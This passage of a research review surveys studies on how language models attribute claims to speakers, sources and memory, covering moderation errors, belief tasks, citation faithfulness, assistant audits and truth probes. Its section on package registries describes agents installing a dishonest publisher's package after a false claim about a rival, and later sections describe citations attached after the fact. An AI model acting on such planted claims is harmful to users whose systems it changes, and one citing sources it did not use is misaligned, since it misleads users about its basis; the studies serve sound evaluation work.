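
There is similar evidence about the style of a source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, the lone dissenter described a sound method but reported impossible statistics. One example was a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. If about 75 percent of customers stay, the interval should be about

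2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points wide.

When the models reviewed that claim on its own, all six identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. In the group chat, the impossible statistics still gave the dissenter about 74 percent of the extra influence that valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in only 29 percent of cases, though this was more often than the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read, and in about half of those cases it still relied on the dissenter. Technical jargon that didn't suit the subject had almost no influence, so the models were not completely superficial.

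Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every prompt that reduced reliance on the impossible statistics also reduced reliance on valid ones. That conclusion seems too strong for Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, an instruction to check the numbers lowered the model's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05.

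The best evidence of good judgement comes from the test with swapped records, because a model can judge a source's reliability there only from its record in the text, not from its name. GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 (with an effect of 88 points) and Grok 4.3 did well on that test. But the observers were invented, and none of these studies compared a respected kind of source with a poor record to an obscure one with a good record. A test could compare a civil registry that had been right four times out of eight with a social media user who had been right seven times out of eight. This would show whether a model can give up its preference for institutions when the evidence goes against them.

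## When do models mistake a reported claim for an asserted one?

Weighing a source only helps if the model has credited the claim to the right person. Suppose one person posts "The vaccine is an experimental gene therapy", and another replies that "The vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" is a false claim. The first person asserts the sentence, using it to describe the vaccine, while the second only mentions it to say something about the sentence itself.

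Philosophers call this the use–mention distinction. Quotation marks are its clearest sign, but people often leave them out online. Readers must then infer from context who is asserting the claim.

### Quoting treated as endorsing

The distinction matters in content moderation, where software decides which posts to remove. People who challenge hateful or false posts, a practice called counterspeech, often repeat part of them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, took 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply from existing datasets. On average, the reply repeated a run of three or four words from the post. The researchers then asked several systems whether each text was hate speech or misinformation.

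| System | Replies to hate flagged as hate | Hateful posts missed | Replies to misinformation flagged as misinformation | False posts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% | – | – |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| RoBERTa fake-news classifier | – | – | 97.9% | 5.1% |

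GPT-4 did best overall, but it still flagged about one reply in ten. When the researchers asked it directly whether the harmful words were used or mentioned, it did worse, mistaking 20 percent of replies to hate and 23 percent of replies to misinformation for uses. It flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had misjudged this way and 4.5 percent of the others. This is consistent with one mistake causing the other, although a confusingly written reply could also cause both. Prompts that explained the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors.

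Some open models did much worse on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences grouped by type. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that sentences quoting hate speech to condemn it were the hardest type for all three models tested. Llama 3 got 94 percent of them wrong, Flan-T5 85 percent and Mistral 77 percent. The models made fewer errors when the sentence referred to the hate speech without quoting it (80, 69 and 42 percent), so the quoted words seem to cause some of the errors.

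There is little evidence on the newest models. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, that contain the same slur. In one pair, the sentences mean "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". Simple word-based classifiers got both sentences right in at most 82 percent of pairs. An unnamed frontier model got everything right, but it had helped write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an upper limit. The labels are also questionable, because "She was called [slur]" counts as misogynistic use even though it reports what somebody else said. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can detect that a sentence condemns the slur, which is easier than detecting whether the writer is using it.

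Slurs that a community has reclaimed raise a related problem. A speaker who uses one with pride is using the word, not mentioning it, but the reader again has to consider who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested GPT-4o and seven other language-model systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the communities, and none reliably agreed with the labels. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so the prompts that helped with counterspeech in 2024 may not work for every case that depends on the speaker.

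### "Do I believe that?"

A model can also recognise a report and then answer the wrong question about it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. In one of its 13 tasks, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" X is true in half of the questions and false in the rest, but the right answer is always yes, because the user has just stated that belief.

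A 2025 study tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6 percent. Falsehood had a much smaller effect on statements like "Mary believes that X", where it lowered accuracy by 15.5 percent in older models and 1.6 percent in newer ones.

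The newer models can usually separate a person's belief from the facts, and they fail mainly when that person is the user. A likely reason is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found further support for this explanation. They gave the same task to ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, using 18 expressions in total, including "believe". For each expression, they subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones. The average gap was 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning the models were less accurate on true claims.

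The reversal makes sense if the models are judging whether the user's attitude is correct. They tend to answer no when the user is mistaken, whether by believing something false or by doubting something true.

The result for "I vaguely remember" is harder to interpret because "remember" is normally a factive verb. Nobody can remember that London is the capital of France, because it isn't, so answering no is defensible. But "certain" is not factive and its gap was almost as large, so factive verbs can't explain the whole pattern.

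Nguyen and Salim also examined the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering. In about 43 percent of a sample, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25 percent of the time if they checked it and 76 percent of the time if they took another approach. To test whether checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows accuracy on false claims.

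| Wording | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding the check removed about 63 percent of the errors for the four ordinary belief expressions, and 43 percent for "I vaguely remember". Nguyen and Salim call this problem task confusion: the models can confirm that someone holds a belief, but they answer whether the belief is true instead. This explains most of the errors, but not the remaining fifth or more of wrong answers.

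The confusion is also partly visible in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when a model produces a new one. All ten models attended more to a false claim when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

To test whether this attention caused the errors, the researchers reduced it while the models were answering. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so subtracting 2 from a claim token's score cuts its weight relative to the other text to *e*⁻², or about 14 percent, of its original value. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. Accuracy on false claims fell only from 83 to 80 percent when the model was asked "Is it true that X?", so it had not simply started saying yes to everything. In Qwen3.5-9B,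 average accuracy rose by one point, and the effects in the other eight models were smaller, mixed or absent. Attention to the claim therefore causes some of the errors in at least one model, but suppressing it is not a general solution.

### When a user wants the claim checked

Users rarely ask a chatbot whether they hold a belief they have just stated. A user who writes "I believe the last train leaves at eleven, so should I go now?" wants the model to check the departure time. A reply that confirmed only that the user holds this belief would be unhelpful, and the user might miss the train.

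In other situations, the belief itself is the important information. A psychiatrist's notes should record what a patient believes, even if it is false. Nguyen and Salim give note-taking, brainstorming and emotional support as further examples. They warn that telling a model not to fact-check could also suppress corrections that users need.

A good answer can often confirm what the user said they believe and also correct it, as in "Yes, you said you believe it leaves at eleven, but the timetable says half past ten." KaBLE's multiple-choice format (yes, no or undeterminable) doesn't allow such an answer. A wrong answer on the test may therefore correspond to a useful correction in an ordinary chat, but would be an error in a medical record or the minutes of a meeting.

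### A competitor's claim read as fact

Software agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can be too ready to accept a claim, whereas the KaBLE models were too ready to dispute one. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that had to choose between two software packages in a public registry, where publishers write their own descriptions. In one case, the publisher of a package called poolwarden falsely claims that development of a rival, connreef, has stopped and that poolwarden has replaced it. The agent installs poolwarden, even though the registry's own data show that connreef was updated 14 months more recently and has 69 times as many weekly downloads.

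The researchers built 72 cases of this kind. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72, and never chose it when the false sentence was absent. Other models varied widely. When the agents had to call an installation tool, Claude Opus 5 installed the wrong package in 43 of the 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

Louck and colleagues compare the agent's mistake with a rule from authorization logic, a family of formal languages that computer systems use to decide who may do what. In one of these languages, DKAL, a listener who hears a claim from *q* "learns only that q said foo", where "foo" stands for any claim. The listener needs a further rule to conclude that the claim is true. Another system writes such a rule as

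*A* controls *s* ≡ (*A* says *s*) ⊃ *s*,

which means that if *A* has authority over the statement *s*, then *s* follows from the fact that *A* says it. A publisher plausibly has this authority over statements about its own package, but not over statements about a competitor's. Louck and colleagues call this entitlement "standing". A computer can check it without finding out whether the claim is true, because it only has to compare the publisher with the subject of the claim. Bengio and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, relies on the same separation between a claim and the fact that someone made it.

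An obvious remedy is to tell the agent who is speaking. Louck and colleagues tested this and several stronger measures on gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and also measured how often each one changed the agent's choice between honest packages.

| Change to the description | Wrong package chosen | Honest choices changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher named as the speaker | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Publisher named, with a warning that nobody has checked the description | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
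| Claim about the competitor kept, with a note that it must not decide the choice | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Claim about the competitor deleted | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

Naming the publisher made no difference, because the agent already understood who was making the claim. In one reply, it wrote that the dishonest package's documentation "explicitly states" that its rival is no longer in development, and then chose the package for that reason. It attributed the claim correctly but still treated it as established. Similarly, several models in the previous section identified the observer with the better record and then ignored that record.

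In the three cases where the note didn't work, the agent made a real attribution error. It took the note for a warning from the registry about the honest package, so a note meant to weaken the claim made it look official. Digital signatures had a similar effect. A valid signature confirms who published a package and nothing about its competitors, but in half of the replies the model cited it as a reason to believe the claim.

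Rewriting the false sentence as hearsay from an anonymous third party barely helped either, since the sentence kept 94 percent of its effect. The agent also made mistakes when it had the right evidence and a clear instruction to choose the package with the more recent update. It chose the wrong one in 45 of 72 cases, and in at least one of these it quoted both dates correctly.

The experiment on naming the publisher used a single model, which was misled by the false sentence every time. Attribution might help a model that is less easily misled. Deleting claims about competitors removes a true warning about an abandoned package as readily as a false one. This would rarely happen, since the check flagged only 6 of 645 honest pairs of descriptions. Deletion also offers no protection against publishers who lie about their own packages.

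### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Another way to test whether a model considers the speaker is to use a sentence that could be true but would be absurd to assert. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. In symbols, the sentence is *p* ∧ ¬B(*p*), where B(*p*) means that the speaker believes *p*, and this is not a contradiction.

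The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds odd. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the first half implies that the speaker believes it is raining and the second half denies this. The oddness disappears if the speaker reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe it", because reading a sentence aloud does not assert it. For much the same reason, Cuzco Quechua speakers can mark a claim as hearsay and then deny it.

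Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, 11 of them open, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They then asked the models whether it made sense for a character named Robin to say each sentence. Nearly all the models ranked the Moorean sentence, which ends "but I don't believe that", between the coherent one and the contradiction, as people do.

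Context affected the models' answers as it should. When Robin was reading the first half aloud, the models accepted the Moorean sentence 53 points more often with step-by-step reasoning and 40 points more often without it. For the coherent sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points. The models can therefore distinguish asserting words from merely reading them aloud, at least when the text makes the situation clear.

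The researchers then asked whether this ability came from reasoning about the speaker. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

P(situation, given the sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(speaker says the sentence in that situation).

The test used 12 situations that Robin might be in. In one part, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In a separate part, the model was given one of the sentences and rated how likely each situation was. If the model follows the formula, it should rule out every situation in which it predicts Robin would not say the sentence.

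Most models' judgments as listeners did not match their judgments as speakers. In one situation, Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most models predicted that Robin would say the skywalk is not safe, and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." As listeners, they judged that someone who said the latter could plausibly be in Robin's situation. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model families accepted between 2 and 34 percent of the situations they should have ruled out. With reasoning, they accepted between 27 and 58 percent.

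Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences rather than deriving it from the speaker's state of mind. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, which supports this conclusion. The mismatch between speaker and listener is weaker evidence. A listener who hears a very odd sentence has to explain it, and may reasonably consider that the speaker has broken the usual norms. People might show the same mismatch, but the researchers did not give them this part of the test.

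### One failure or several?

Moderation systems, models tested on KaBLE and agents that choose packages all respond to a claim when they should respond to the fact that someone made it. These errors could reflect a single weakness, in which the content of a claim overrides the words around it. The attention results from KaBLE fit that idea, as do the high error rates for counterspeech that quotes hate speech.

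But the details suggest several different problems. A moderation system that flags counterspeech attributes the claim to the wrong person. The models tested on KaBLE usually attribute the belief to the right person, since the newer ones handle "Mary believes" almost perfectly, but they answer a different question. The package agent attributes the claim to the right source but doesn't discount it. In the Moore's paradox study, the models mostly gave the right judgement, but it is unclear how they reached it. Each test used different models, so nobody knows whether a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others.

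An instruction not to check facts helped the models tested on KaBLE, but it could make a package agent even easier to fool, because that agent needed to compare the publisher's claim with the registry's dates. A single instruction about fact-checking is therefore unlikely to work for both.

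## Can models tell what they were told from what they generated or remembered?

In a conversation with a chatbot, some claims come from the user and some from the model. Suppose a travel assistant guesses early on that a user is vegetarian, and twenty messages later attributes that guess to the user. If it writes "as you mentioned", the user may not notice the error.

Psychologists call people's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined "reality monitoring", and treat it as part of source monitoring. Models have an advantage over people here because their context normally contains the whole conversation, with markers showing whose turn each passage belongs to. A model can therefore, in principle, look up who introduced a word.

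### Recognising its own words

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a psychological memory test for six open models. In half of the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply the second itself. In both cases, it then answered whether it had been given the second word or had generated it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

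The models were two versions each of Google's Gemma 3 12B and 27B, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. These are mostly mid-sized models from late 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do much better.

When the source question came straight after the word, every model recognised all of its own words. This is weak evidence that the models can identify sources, because a model that always answered "I made it up" would also score 100 percent on its own words. Scores on the supplied words varied widely. When the task was spread over several turns, Llama 3.3 70B recognised all of the supplied words and Gemma 3 12B recognised only 47.9 percent.

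Many of these errors began before the source question, when the models wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied, which makes it unclear whose word it was. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63 percent of trials when it completed the whole task in one reply, and in 10 percent when the task was spread over several turns. With several turns, however, it identified the source of correctly copied words only 53.5 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

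In another experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any source questions. In some runs they also received feedback on their answers. The table shows how often they identified the source correctly.

| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

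Without feedback, the models attributed most of the words to the user, including most of their own. The travel assistant made the same mistake. With similar word lists, people also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

An average can hide the difference between a poor memory and a habit of giving one answer. Ranjan and colleagues therefore calculated a standard measure of discrimination:

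*d′* = *z*(share of own words called "own") − *z*(share of supplied words called "own"),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that calls both kinds of word its own equally often scores 0, whatever its habit. One that gets 84 percent of each kind right scores about 2.

Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 on the shorter lists and 1.6 on the longer ones. One version of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. So most of these models mainly gave a default answer, which for that Gemma model was that the word came from the user.

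The large effect of a short delay is surprising, since the words should still have been in the conversation. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default, so the software may have dropped the earliest turns of longer conversations, leaving the models to guess. But Llama 3.3 70B did well with the same software, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What feedback changed

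The feedback, given with each new trial, stated whether the previous answer was right. It closed the gap between the two kinds of word but did not raise average accuracy. Overall, the models became more likely to call a word their own, but no better at distinguishing the two kinds.

Individual models reacted very differently to feedback. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly on the shorter lists, from a *d′* of 2.0 to 2.3. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, which means it tended to give the wrong answer for both kinds of word. Guessing would have scored near 0, so the model still had some information about the source but applied it in reverse. Feedback also made the models miscopy supplied words more often.

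The models were more confident in their correct answers in the immediate test, but not after the delay. In the delayed test, confidence in right and wrong answers within the same run differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Right answers received 0.06 points more than wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points less with feedback. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

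Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the feedback was too thin to help, because it identified mistakes without explaining them. The results for Llama 3.3 70B point to a more specific problem, which is that its confidence ratings partly reflected whether a word was supplied or its own instead of the chance of being right. With feedback on the shorter lists, its accuracy improved, but its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. Within the supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better than before. The reversal came from the difference in its confidence between supplied words and its own.

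The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't show what inside the models causes these results. Word pairs are also very different from factual claims in a real conversation. Still, asking one of these models "Are you sure I told you that?" would not be a reliable check.

### When a document and the model's memory agree

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the context before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The user then has to work out whether the model read the answer in a document or already knew it. The answer usually shows which one the model followed if the document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as in the EoBench experiments, but it looks the same either way if the two agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) named this problem.

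Citing a source while answering from memory can lead to errors later, even if the two agree now. Suppose a model cites a hospital's guideline for a drug dose but answers from memory, and both give the same dose. If the hospital then changes the dose, the model may keep giving the old one. Its earlier answers would not have revealed the problem, because they matched the guideline.

Yu and colleagues looked for a sign of this in the models' activations. Their method compares two runs of the same model:

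1. The model responds to a prompt without the document, and then again with the document in its context.
2. In both runs, the researchers record the activations at the last token in selected layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. Call these *h*₀ without the document and *h*₁ with it.
3. For each layer, they calculate the difference *h*₁ − *h*₀, which shows how the document changed the model's internal state.
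4. Using 100 of the passages, they find the direction *v* in which these differences vary most. They then measure how far each difference extends in that direction, shift = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) · *v*. This reduces thousands of activations to one number per layer.
5. They train a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on 250 short Wikipedia passages per model. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "seen" passage than to a randomly chosen "unseen" one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 and averaged 0.84. The best methods that used only how predictable the text was to the model scored 0.55 to 0.60. Withholding the models' outputs from the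 classifier made almost no difference, so nearly all of the information came from the activations.

The classifier predicts whether a text was in the model's training data, not whether an answer came from memory. A model may have been trained on an article and still take the answer from the copy in its prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a step towards identifying the source of an answer.

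The method may also not detect even this much. The researchers counted passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. But the models came out in 2024, and their developers probably trained them on much later copies of Wikipedia. Some of the "unseen" passages may have been in the training data, and the classifier may partly have learned to separate older material from newer. Matching the two groups by topic changed the results little in three models, but it did not remove the difference in date.

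On another collection, MIMIR, the method performed at chance, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where MIMIR's seen and unseen texts came from. That explanation is hard to accept because such a difference should make the groups easier to tell apart, and the method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of books whose two groups differed in the same way. More likely, either the models had seen both of MIMIR's groups, or the method depends on differences between texts that have little to do with training.

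A more direct approach is to change the document and see whether the answer changes. If someone edits the dose in a guideline and the model still gives the old one, it was probably not relying on the guideline. This test requires an extra run for every claim, and most users have only the answer and its citations.

### What a citation shows

A citation doesn't prove where an answer came from. The cited source may exist without supporting the claim, or support it without having influenced the answer. The table uses the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany as an example.

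| Property | How to check it | Example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source exists | Open the link | The model invented an article about Berlin |
| The source supports the claim | Read it | The page is real but only praises Berlin's nightlife |
| The answer depended on the source | Change the source and run the model again | The page names Berlin as the capital, but the model answered from memory and found the page afterwards |

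The usual standard for support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage *P* along with the statement *s*, and an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence

"According to *P*, *s*."

In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out, so the answer passes the test. Before applying the test, the reader has to fill in who "he" is and which album the user meant.

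The phrase "according to" works much like a reportative, so a false statement can pass the test if the source makes it. Rashkin and colleagues intended this and left the truth of the claim and the quality of the source to other measures.

The test also doesn't cover how the system arrived at its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the claim. Some systems write the answer and then search for a document to support it. Their citations can be correct but not faithful, because the document played no part in producing the answer. Other systems cite documents while writing, which makes faithfulness possible but doesn't guarantee it.

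### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues studied how a model chooses its citations by testing Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that text as well.

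When the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12 percent of the time if the document came from an unrelated question, 57 percent if the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited the document for something else.

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57 percent of the altered documents received a citation. They conclude that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, but the experiment didn't measure how many ordinary citations were wrong. Command-R+ often cited several documents for one phrase, as in the *Rocky* example, where it kept its original sources and added the Nixon text. An extra citation like this is a mistake, but the original ones may still have been faithful.

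Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one. In one example, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

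This happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. The rule of one citation per sentence probably explains part of the difference from the earlier 57 percent, though the models also differed.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would have cited each passage without the added words. It almost never would have cited the passages it had previously ignored. The check mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of these had a citation before the change, and between 79 and 90 percent still had one somewhere in the answer afterward, so the high rate alone is not evidence that the added words caused the citations.

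A citation that moves in this way shows that the model was partly matching words. It doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, since the model could have read the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan add that their prompt told the model to use only the passages, and after the change the cartoon summary did contain the words of the claim, so citing it could count as a poor attempt to follow the prompt. Either way, the citation would mislead a user who wanted to know what the answer was based on.

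Rewarding a model for correct answers did not fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Most differences from the original model could be due to chance, and the only clear one was 3 points in the wrong direction. The study would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. However, the agents could not run their own searches in this test, so they may behave differently in normal use.

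The result makes sense because the reward in that training did not depend on the citations. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting phrases during training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows them. This would discourage word-matching, but a model could learn to ignore planted phrases and still answer from memory.

### Audits of AI assistants

Auditors of commercial assistants can see only the answers and the links. They can check whether a source exists and supports a claim, but not whether the answer depended on it.

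In one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists found significant problems in 45 percent of answers and sourcing problems in 31 percent. A companion toolkit lists the kinds of sourcing error, including invented links and syndicated articles credited to the wrong outlet. Crediting the wrong outlet can make one report look like several independent ones, which matters for the earlier calculation about copied reports.

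The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. More recent audits by other organisations used different methods, so their results don't show whether assistants have improved since 2025.

One of them covers AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis the *New York Times* requested from Oumi, a company that builds tools for checking AI output. Oumi ran difficult factual questions through Google and assessed 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3.

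| Result | Share of overviews |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, with every claim supported by the cited sources | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Incorrect | 9% |

So an overview could give the right answer without its sources supporting everything in it, and more than half did. Some of the unsupported claims may have come from parametric knowledge, but the audit couldn't test this. Webb calls such claims hallucinations, which can mislead because a claim the cited text doesn't support may still be true.

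The standard was also strict, because one unsupported detail disqualified an overview. When claims were counted individually, 67 percent had support. Oumi checked each claim mainly against the passage that Google's link pointed to, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the same page. AI models did the checking, and people reviewed only a small sample of their verdicts. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some reference answers were wrong, but wrong reference answers affect the accuracy figure more than the support figures.

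Oumi also compared Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both. Correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, while correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent. The sample is small, but the second rise is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. This result agrees with Khan and Bhuyan's finding that models can get better at answering without getting better at citing.

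A link can also be real and support the claim without telling the reader who is behind the site. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Voters would have needed to know who ran these sites to judge how much to believe them.

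Citing a poor source is different from accepting what it claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a more favourable result from a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

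Readers may give citations more credit than these audits justify. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, by tairc, reports that participants in a 2025 experiment trusted a model's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with, so it is unclear how much reading the sources lowered their trust.

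## Do models' internal states separate what is true from what someone said?

Readers can't tell from an answer and its citations how a model arrived at a claim, so some researchers examine the model's activations. When a model reads "Maria said the bridge is closed", its activations might carry one signal for whether the bridge is closed and another for what Maria said. If they carry only one signal, a tool that appears to detect truth may be picking up what someone said.

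### How a linear probe works

After a model reads a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France", its activations at the last token of a given layer form a vector *x*, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

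Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. To train the probe, researchers collect activations for many statements that they have labelled true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0), and adjust *w* and *b* to reduce the average of

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate. Researchers call this a truth direction if the probe separates true statements from false ones. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

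A probe uses whatever best separates its training examples. If the true statements are also more familiar or more widely believed, the direction it finds may track familiarity or popular belief instead of truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can also learn the task from its training examples without revealing what the model's activations represent.

Even if a probe detects truth, the model's later layers may not use that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations, either by pushing them along the probe's direction or by replacing them with activations from another text, and see whether the model's answer changes.

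### Searching for truth without labels

People supply the labels for an ordinary probe, so the probe may learn what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
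2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from one and the average for all the "No" versions from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", while reducing the average of

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

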